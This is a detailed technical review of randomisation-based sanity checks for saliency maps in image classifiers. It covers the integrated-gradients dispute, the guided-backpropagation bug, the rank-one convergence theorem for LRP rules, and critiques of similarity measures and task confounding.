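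Two reviewers thought that this argument proved less than it seemed to. One replied that a network with a single convolutional layer really is an edge detector followed by a sum, so a map that shows edges may be correct. The six-pixel example supports this objection, since slightly raising the third pixel would raise the output and slightly raising the first would do nothing. The other reviewer noted that the maps were only somewhat similar to the edge detector's output and that the differences might reflect the model. The argument also doesn't distinguish the methods that passed from those that failed, because it derives edges for the plain gradient, whose maps of a deep random network look like noise.

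Even before training, the arrangement of a network's layers extracts useful information from images. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), cites an experiment in which Alain and Bengio trained a simple classifier on the features of a random convolutional network and got only 2% of MNIST test digits wrong. A map that ignores the weights may therefore still reflect the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a map for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, but it would not show whether a classifier relies on snow.

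### The dispute over black pixels and signs

The workshop paper made a broader claim than its successor. According to its abstract, networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, with no exception for any method. Its only numerical measure was Spearman correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the similarity came from how the comparison handled black pixels and the signs of attributions. They examined only integrated gradients, and only on MNIST.

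Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black reference input, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the weights are. If the comparison uses absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in the maps from before and after the weights are randomised, and the ties raise the correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the other two score 1 and 2 in one map and 2 and 1 in the other. The maps rank the two non-black pixels in opposite order, yet their Spearman correlation is 0.98.

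For large images this can be calculated in general. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated, the expected correlation is

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly also found a correlation above 0.8 in a simulation where half the values were shared zeros. The near-perfect correlations for integrated gradients on MNIST are therefore close to what two unrelated maps would produce.

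They repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images and measured the correlation in three ways.

| Comparison of integrated-gradients maps | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | close to 1 |
| Absolute values, nonzero pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The correlation among nonzero pixels fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer's weights were randomised, and then levelled off. It didn't fall to zero because each score still includes the pixel's brightness as a factor, so bright pixels tend to have large scores in both maps. To check this, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. The trained and randomised networks' maps were therefore no more alike than two of these random products.

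The average signed correlation could be zero even if randomisation only reversed the sign of the whole map for half of the images and left the other half unchanged, because the correlations of −1 and 1 would cancel. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes reverses the whole map under the positive-only rule, so they also compared each map with the inverted original and kept the higher SSIM. With integrated gradients, more than the overall sign changes. In Sundararajan and Taly's pictures, different parts of an "8" switch between positive and negative, and the trained network's scores follow whole strokes while those of the randomised networks are broken up.

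The total of the scores also approached zero as the randomisation proceeded, because the logit for the original label fell.

Sundararajan and Taly are right that the numbers in an integrated-gradients map depend on the weights. They say they have not shown that the methods are trustworthy, and they agree that viewers look at pictures rather than numbers. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues responded to their criticism by reporting the correlation both with and without signs. The result still holds for photographs, where black pixels explain less of it. An unsigned picture of integrated gradients, which discards the signs, the part of the map that responds most to the weights, can look much the same for a trained network and a partly random one.

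The choice of measure still affects results. *Playing the Network Backward* uses the cascading test with HOG similarity and Spearman correlation of absolute values, which can't detect a change of sign. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how far measures can diverge on the same maps. After full randomisation, the maps built into its image transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation of the patch scores was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 10.9%, when chance would give 10%. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two smooth maps with no negative scores, because their shared level outweighs the small differences between patches.

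### The error in the guided backpropagation results

Sixt and colleagues reran the cascading test in 2020 and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They traced the difference to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged even when the randomisation reached the early layers.

The bug undermines the most dramatic form of the original finding, that guided backpropagation gives the same map for a trained network and a completely random one. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this with a hand X-ray and a network that estimates children's bone age. The maps from the trained network and its random copy were almost indistinguishable. Because the copy's early layers were also random, this comparison is no longer reliable evidence.

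In the corrected test on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues still found the narrower result that guided backpropagation's maps stay identical when the last layer is random. This is enough for the method to fail, because the last layer decides which class the network predicts. Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and hardly at all on the part of the network that turns these into a decision.

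The result for Guided Grad-CAM was doubtful for another reason. Its map is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it must change when Grad-CAM changes, unless Grad-CAM changes only where guided backpropagation is zero. Yet Adebayo and colleagues reported a large change for Grad-CAM and almost none for Guided Grad-CAM. Before publication, a reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. It is unclear whether this had the same cause as the later bug.

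Guided backpropagation becomes insensitive to the last layer's weights in large networks, where many active units pass a positive signal under any set of output weights. Its rule for a single ReLU does not cause this by itself. In the small network, changing A's output weights from (2, −1) to (−2, 1) changes A's map from (4, −2) to (−1, 3), because the signal now passes through h₂ instead of h₁.

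Whether the map changes also depends on the activation function. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied cascading randomisation to three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. They scored the visible changes in the maps for 15 images, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. EfficientDet-D0, one of the three, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and gives the plain gradient. These maps turned to noise when the weights were randomised.

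| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method did not change its score. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the model than on the attribution method. Their sample is small and their scoring is subjective. The low score for Faster R-CNN also shows a weakness of SSIM. Randomising this detector's weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns were alike, even though their centre had moved across the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task distorted the original results too, so a result from one model and dataset may not hold for another.

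## Matrix analysis: why some propagation rules ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason why the positive-only rule fails the randomisation tests. The rule averages relevance at every layer, and after enough layers the distribution of relevance barely depends on where it started. The upper layers, which decide the class, can then make the whole map stronger or weaker but hardly change its pattern. The argument concerns the rule itself, so it applies to any network that meets the argument's conditions.

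### The backward pass as a chain of matrices

An LRP rule turns each layer into a matrix. The column for a unit lists the fractions of its relevance that go to the units below. The whole map is then

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ · v

where Z₁ is the matrix of the layer next to the input, Zₙ is that of the last layer, and v holds the starting relevance, which is the explained logit in one position and 0 elsewhere. If the rule conserves relevance, every column adds up to 1. Under the positive-only rule, no entry is negative either. The fractions depend on the activations as well as the weights, so every photograph has its own set of matrices.

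Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. The matrix then has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The table shows two classes whose relevance starts at different units. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
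|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

The difference between the two units shrinks to a fifth at each layer. After ten layers it is about one ten-millionth, and both classes have the map (0.5, 0.5).

The product of the matrices is then very close to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of c. Software usually rescales a map before showing it, so different starting vectors give maps that look the same, apart from a possible change of sign.

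Non-negative fractions that add up to 1 can also be read as probabilities, which is how *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes excitation backpropagation. A walker starts at the logit and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next unit with these probabilities. The chance that it ends at a given pixel is that pixel's share of the relevance. After enough mixing, its final position does not depend on which logit it started from. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related formal account, in which relevance is a flow through the network and non-negative fractions lead to random walks of this kind.

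### The shrinking cone and its conditions

Each column of Z₁ is the map that one first-layer unit would produce on its own. A second-layer unit's map is a weighted average of these maps, and a third-layer unit's map is a weighted average of the second-layer maps. This averaging makes the maps more alike with each layer. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as arrows that mark out a cone. The arrows for each further layer lie inside the previous cone, so the cone narrows towards a single direction. Negative fractions allow a rule to subtract one map from another, which can take the result outside the cone.

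Their theorem covers a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. The product converges to a rank-one matrix if the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if their units pass relevance to entirely different units below.

The proof in the appendix also excludes columns with a single nonzero entry, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. The positive-only rule doesn't need this condition, because its columns add up to 1. The overlap of two columns is the sum of the smaller entry in each row. If every pair of columns overlaps by at least s, each layer shrinks the difference between two relevance vectors with the same total to at most 1 − s times its previous size. In the example, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which gives the factor of 0.2.

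The conditions fail in the small network from the earlier sections. At x = (2, 1), only x₁ contributes positively to h₁, and only x₂ to h₂. The two columns are therefore at right angles, and relevance from the two hidden units does not mix. The positive-only rule gives (5, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, so its maps clearly distinguish the classes. In contrast, layers in image classifiers have hundreds of units, and two units in a fully connected layer will nearly always share some positive inputs.

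Networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters too. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Even with half the entries set to zero, non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the result was indistinguishable from a single direction at the computer's numerical precision.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit receives input from only part of the layer below. In a 1 × 1 convolution, a unit receives input only from its own position in the image, so relevance mixes among the channels at each position but not across positions. The upper layers can still determine how much relevance a position gets, but not how it is divided among the channels there.

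Each 3 × 3 convolution extends a unit's reach by one step in every direction, so two units six steps apart begin to share inputs after three layers. The feature maps in the last part of ResNet-50 are only 7 × 7, so a few such layers connect opposite edges of the image. Mixing across the larger feature maps near the pixels takes more layers.

### Class information against noise

A matrix with rows (1.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1.6) also conserves relevance, because each of its columns adds up to 1. If it replaces the example's matrix, relevance that starts at (1, 0) becomes (1.6, −0.6), then (2.92, −1.92), then (5.824, −4.824). The other class gives the same values with the two units swapped. The difference between the units grows by a factor of 2.2 per layer, so the two classes' maps are easy to tell apart.

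Small disturbances grow just as fast. If 1% of the starting relevance moves from one unit to the other, each score changes by about 0.11 after three layers and by about 27 after ten, although the total is still 1.

In any symmetrical matrix of this form, each unit passes a fraction a of its relevance straight down and 1 − a to its neighbour, so every layer multiplies the difference between the two units' relevance by 2a − 1. The size of the difference shrinks when both fractions are positive and grows when one is negative. It stays the same only if a is 0 or 1, when no mixing takes place. Large networks have more freedom, because successive layers can amplify different patterns, but there is still a trade-off between shrinking differences and amplifying them. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* names division by small values as the main drawback of existing LRP methods, and such divisions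 produce fractions like 100 and −99. Its own rule avoids these divisions except at residual connections, but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

Negative fractions are necessary to escape the theorem, but they don't guarantee that class information survives. Under the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, the size of a contribution has no effect if it is the only one of its sign. Suppose two units get their only positive contribution from the same unit below, and their only negative contribution from the same other unit. Their columns are then identical, so a single layer erases the difference between them.

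Sixt and colleagues found that the αβ rule still converged at this common setting. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs, and on a six-layer network trained on small images. They introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. Without changing the weights, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downward with the rule, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. A value near 1 means that the relevance from above no longer affects the direction of the result.

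They followed 1,000 paths, using five random vectors per image. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules, but not for LRP-0 or DeepLIFT. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network.

In convolutional layers, this measure compares the vectors position by position, so a value of 0.99 does not rule out that the upper layers move relevance from one part of the image to another. Sixt and colleagues checked for this with the random-logit test, which compares whole maps. For each photograph, they computed one map for the correct class and another for a random class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

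They also used the positive-only rule to explain VGG-16's outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of absolute differences) was 0.000371.

The cascading randomisation test split the methods in the same way. For the converging group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. This group included deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and two methods that the earlier tests did not cover, RectGrad and PatternAttribution. RectGrad passes down only the largest contributions, while PatternAttribution estimates from data which part of a unit's input carries the signal. The theorem does not cover PatternAttribution, and the argument that it converges depends partly on measurements from one set of estimated patterns.

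Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found that LRP maps hardly change with the class being explained. They used the bounded-input rule for the pixels and the positive-only rule elsewhere. On three networks, the maps for the three most probable classes looked almost identical to each other and to a map for ten random classes together. The paper attributes this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, because the same units are active and the same maxima are selected whatever the class.

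Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the small network supports their view. Both hidden units are active for both classes, yet the plain gradient is (5, −5) for A and (−6, 13) for B. The set of active units limits where relevance can go, but signed weights can still divide it differently for each class.

The fault was easy to overlook because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map that ignores the class will usually highlight that object anyway. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, avoided this problem by explaining the second most probable class. They ran VGG-16 on 50,000 images and covered a small patch around the highest-scoring pixel. When they used the same combination of LRP rules as Gu and colleagues, covering the patch raised the probability of the explained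 class, and so did covering a random patch. They infer that the patch around the highest-scoring pixel usually lay on the main object, so covering it removed evidence for the competing class.

Insensitivity to the later layers matters less when simple local features are enough for the task. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's scans, where the disease affects the whole brain and the image contains no conflicting evidence. A map of local features could then be useful even if it would look much the same for the opposite diagnosis.

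### Why DeepLIFT keeps class information

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but allows each to turn into the other. For a unit whose value is above its reference value, the rule for positive relevance is

r⁺(lower) = W⁺ᵀ r⁺(upper) + W⁻ᵀ r⁻(upper)

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. (The r terms are multipliers, which DeepLIFT multiplies by each feature's distance from the reference at the end.) The second term turns negative relevance into positive relevance when it passes through a negative weight. In the small network, with a reference of zero, it supplies the 2 points out of 10 that x₁ receives through h₂.

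Sixt and colleagues then removed the exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relewance only through negative ones. This leaves two separate chains of matrices. Both should converge, because the positive chain is non-negative and the product of any two non-positive matrices in the negative chain is also non-negative. The altered method was among the fastest to converge, although numerical errors spoiled its results in the first layers of ResNet-50. This supports the theory more strongly than the comparison between methods does, because the only change was to the step that, according to the theory, prevents convergence.

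### Composites and contrastive maps

A composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top avoids convergence in those layers. Sixt and colleagues tested two such composites, which applied the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 2. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mostly by scaling them locally, making some areas stronger and others weaker. The top layers could indicate roughly where the evidence was, but not which details mattered.

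The composites helped less on ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer. Below it, an average-pooling layer sends the same relevance vector to every position, and the small feature maps then mix quickly. The theorem doesn't cover composites built on LRP-γ, because LRP-γ keeps some negative fractions, and the experiments didn't include those composites.

Contrastive methods subtract a map for the alternatives from the map for the class. Gu and colleagues keep the positive part of the difference:

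contrastive LRP = max(0, R − R_alternatives)

The second map starts with the same total relevance as the first. One version spreads it equally over all the other classes, and the other version reverses the signs of the explained class's output weights. In photographs of zebras and elephants, the contrastive maps picked out the right animal, while ordinary LRP highlighted both.

They also replaced a 9 × 9 patch at the highest-scoring pixel with average values and measured the average drop in the correct class's activation over 50,000 images.

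| Choice of patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, equal spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The gain over LRP was clear on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, but small on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16 even though its maps barely depend on the class, so this test mostly measures how well a map finds the main object.

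Subtraction recovers class information but doesn't prevent its loss. In the example with positive fractions, the two maps after three layers differ by (0.008, −0.008), and the contrastive map is (0.008, 0). This map highlights the right unit, but it is based on less than 1% of the relevance, which readers can't see once the map is rescaled. With more units per layer, the remaining difference would come mostly from whichever pattern shrinks slowest as relevance propagates down through the layers. Sixt and colleagues also conclude that the underlying convergence remains.

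Iwana and colleagues object to the equal spread for another reason. ImageNet has about 60 classes of birds, and penalising them all equally can cancel features needed to identify a particular bird. They start from the gradient of the softmax instead, which penalises each alternative in proportion to its probability. If the explained class has a probability of 0.6 and two others have 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. When they explained the second most probable class, covering the patch chosen by this method lowered that class's probability more than covering the patch chosen by any other method. The method still tended to fail when the object filled the image or was only a minor part of it.

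*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) applies the contrast earlier in the backward pass, at the last fully connected layer. There, contrastive excitation backpropagation computes the positive fractions for the class's weights and for the same weights with their signs reversed, then takes the difference. This introduces negative values and makes the maps more sensitive to the class. But every layer below still uses non-negative fractions, and Sixt and colleagues point out that adding more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again.

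### Guided backpropagation as partial recovery of the image

Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because a fixed chain of matrices can't describe it. It sets negative signals to zero as it propagates them backward, so the connections it uses depend on the signal. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever logit it is computed for.

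A filter is on only if it points broadly in the same direction as its image patch. Suppose eight filters of equal length point in evenly spaced directions, and one matches the patch. That filter and its neighbours at 45° on either side are on. If the signals from the layer above are 1 for the matching filter, 1 for one neighbour and −1 for the other, the plain gradient adds the first two filters and subtracts the third. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the third filter because its signal is negative, which raises the similarity to 0.92. With many random filters, the components perpendicular to the patch average out among the filters that guided backpropagation keeps, leaving only the direction of the patch.

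This works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 when each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. A random fully connected network has to match the whole image at once, and even with 70,000 hidden units it produced a poorer image than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produced noise in the simple convolutional network but recovered the image once they added max-pooling, which mostly selects active units.

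A trained network recovers only part of the image, because its filters respond to particular patterns such as edges and block the rest. To explain why the class still makes no difference, Nie and colleagues argue that any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer send down nearly the same signal. Their evidence is that histograms of the two units' weights look alike. This is weak evidence because two units can have the same distribution of weights with those weights applied to different inputs.

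Their experiments are more convincing. Over 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen logits differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation's map also looked much the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights, so the trained convolutional layers alone accounted for what it filtered out.

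### A common account of both failures

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule. All three drop terms from the backward pass, and Zheng and colleagues show that this brings the signal closer to the layer's activations. Under idealised assumptions about the weights, a closer match in one layer gives a closer match in the layer below, and so on down to the image. Randomising the weights doesn't disturb this process, so the map hardly changes.

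Their theory requires only that random weights favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues assumed that they were normally distributed. In tests on VGG-16, weights drawn evenly from a ring recovered the image about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn independently between −1 and 1, which favour the diagonals, did much worse.

Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the weights in upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping 0.25% of the inputs in the linear layer. The maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to imply that no change to the upper layers can affect the map. But the theorem does not imply this, because its conditions exclude columns that are zero or share no inputs, and deleting nearly all the weights creates such columns. The experiment does show that maps insensitive to randomising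 the upper layers can still be sensitive to other changes in those layers.

Their treatment of the positive-only rule is also approximate. They replace the rule's denominators with a scaling factor, which they then ignore because software rescales the finished map. But the factor differs between units. In the small network it is 3/4 for h₁ and 1/3 for h₂, so rescaling the whole map can't correct for ignoring it.

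Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses for its decision, rather than scores for its features. That is hard to accept without qualification, because in their own measurements the maps matched the image more closely for a random network than for a trained one, even though a random network has learned nothing about any class.

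## What randomisation tests measure besides dependence on the weights

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do badly on randomisation tests but often do well on perturbation tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on three older convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and traced the conflict to the randomisation test. The group includes Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, who helped introduce LRP in 2015, so it was partly defending its own method.

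Both tests used the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. The randomisation test randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and measured by SSIM how much the maps changed. The perturbation test blurred the 30 square patches with the highest average scores, one after another, and recorded how far the softmax probability fell. In the randomisation test, the maps of the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients changed more than those of guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than all three in the perturbation test.

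One of these variants chooses β separately for each unit. If a unit's positive contributions add up to P and its negative ones to −N, the variant sets β = N/(P − N), which turns the αβ rule into LRP-0. Binder and colleagues then cap β at 3. (The solution printed in the paper has a sign error that would keep β below ½, so the cap would never apply.) For contributions of 100 and −99, LRP-0 passes down 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance, while the capped rule passes down 4 and −3 times. The variant still counts negative evidence, so on a ReLU network any advantage it has over gradient × input must come from limiting this amplification.

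The conflict alone doesn't show which test is at fault. On photographs with one main object, a map that ignores the class can still do well in a perturbation test. Binder and colleagues also concede that perturbation tests use implausible images and depend on the replacement values. They base their case on the flaws they found in the randomisation test itself.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

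For two maps, A and B, the SSIM in each window is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a map of pure noise gets the lowest expected SSIM, which is the best possible score on the test.

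Suppose a method always returns the same pattern, whatever the weights, plus noise that differs from network to network. If the pattern and the noise both have a variance of 1, maps from two networks each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. If the maps also have equal means and the constants in the SSIM formula are negligible, SSIM is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If the noise has a variance of 9 instead, SSIM falls to 2/(10 + 10) = 0.1. The second version seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the pattern doesn't depend on them in either version.

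Binder and colleagues prove that Spearman correlation has the same problem, and so does the mean squared difference between maps after each map is scaled so that its average squared score is 1. With this scaling, two unrelated maps with means near zero have a mean squared difference of about 2. The plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value, a result Binder and colleagues link to shattered gradients.

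This is a good reason not to rank methods by how low their similarity falls. But the noise in a plain gradient differs from the noise in the example, because the gradient is an exact function of the weights. A large change in a gradient map is therefore evidence that the map depends on the weights, though not that a person can learn anything from it. The argument also does not justify a high similarity score, since noise can only explain why other methods score lower.

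Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much the noise matters. (Two of them had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.) Their smooth randomisation test averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

score = SSIM( (1/N) Σᵢ M(x + ηᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ M(x + ηᵢ; f̂) )

M is the attribution map, f the trained network, f̂ the randomised one and ηᵢ the added noise. The averaging is the same as in SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, because more made little difference.

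As expected, the similarity scores of the gradient methods rose, while those of guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues add that noise is arguably a real property of a method, so removing it before the test may misrepresent the maps people see in practice.

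### Similarity that a faithful map should keep

Binder and colleagues also argue that part of the original map should survive when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers are unchanged. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever g is. In the small network, a third input with zero weights to both hidden units would have a score of 0 for any output weights.

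They illustrate this on VGG-16 by randomising all the layers above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. Their LRP composite used the bounded-input rule for the pixels, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. In photographs of a tench, a golf ball and a church, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of the fish and the flagstick kept their relevance. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which uses none of the upper layers, showed much the same pattern.

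Features that both networks ignore raise the similarity for every method, as the black pixels of MNIST do. A pixel that φ ignores has a gradient of zero before and after randomisation, yet the plain gradient's SSIM fell much further than guided backpropagation's on the same networks. Ignored pixels can therefore explain why similarity stays above zero, but they can't explain the gap between the methods unless noise hides the shared pattern in the gradient maps. The smooth test suggests that noise hides only a little of it.

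Randomising weights in a residual network leaves more than the lower layers intact, because the skip connections bypass those weights. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer at a time and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with their original values. When they did this in the last group of layers, the LRP map hardly changed, and nearly all of the relevance went through the skip connection. Since the output was largely the same, a faithful map should have been largely the same too.

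This is a convincing defence against a test that randomises one layer of a residual network. It doesn't apply to cascading randomisation, which starts with the classifier layer. Hedström and colleagues found that randomising that layer alone reduces accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.001, the level of guessing. The defence also doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

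The last of their explanations concerns the size of activations. Take two groups of units that feed the same unit above, and suppose that every activation in the large group is at least K times any activation in the small group. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much as the large one is at most

P = ½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of small activations / number of large ones)

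This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the probability is about 0.03. (The formula assumes that the large group's sum is positive. The theorem as printed includes this condition in the event, which would halve the probability.) With 100 small activations for every large one, the probability rises to 0.25. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them to be low.

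Large activations therefore usually still dominate when the layers above are random. In the small network at x = (2, 1), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, so with random output weights h₂ would outweigh a positive contribution from h₁ only about 10% of the time. But the theorem concerns the size of contributions, and random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of the large contributions should change sign. Binder and colleagues therefore say that the test is most misleading when it compares absolute scores.

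To connect activations to maps, they prove for both the αβ rule and gradient × input that an input with a larger positive contribution to a unit also gets a larger score. Large activations should therefore preserve the structure of gradient × input maps too, yet that method did well on the randomisation test. So large activations don't explain why guided backpropagation and LRP did worse.

### The class-insensitivity findings remain

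Binder and colleagues don't answer the rank-one theorem with any of these arguments. They cite Sixt and colleagues only as researchers who would discard methods for failing the test, and they don't discuss the proof. Their VGG-16 example uses a composite of LRP-γ and LRP-0, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the example supports that composite but not the positive-only rule.

The random-logit test compares the maps for two classes without changing the trained weights. Some similarity between the maps is legitimate, because pixels that the lower layers filter out are irrelevant to both classes and large activations can dominate both logits. But these causes affect every method, so they can't explain why the converging rules gave nearly identical maps for two classes while the other methods didn't. They also can't explain why DeepLIFT began to converge when Sixt and colleagues changed only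 its propagation rule.

Klotz and colleagues give a reason not to treat all similar class maps as failures. Satellite images often have several interdependent labels, such as ships and sea. If the evidence for two classes comes from the same region, their maps should resemble each other. The random-logit test is therefore most informative for classes whose evidence lies in different places.

### Tasks that make the maps differ

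The similarity may also come from the images. On MNIST, a trained network should highlight the digit, since there is nothing else to see, and a random network may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses, so a comparison on one task can't separate the effect of the model from that of the images. They propose averaging over tasks:

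Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x belongs to task t. If Λ is zero, replacing a trained network with a random one has no average effect on the map.

They then built tasks where they knew which part of the image the network had to use. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with 50% probability and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy.

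For photographs, they placed two small images side by side, one from a group that included espressos and the other from a group that included baboons. They trained a ResNet-18 to name the image from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed because, on the example pairs, their maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both images for a random network.

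Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient. Their evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores, and it addresses a narrower question than the one Sixt and colleagues asked. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, and networks trained for different tasks with each other. In each comparison, both the lower and upper layers differ. If the lower layers have learned to respond weakly to baboons, guided backpropagation can highlight the espresso alone, even when its map does not depend on the last layer. A stricter test would be to train one network to recognise both objects and compute a map for each.

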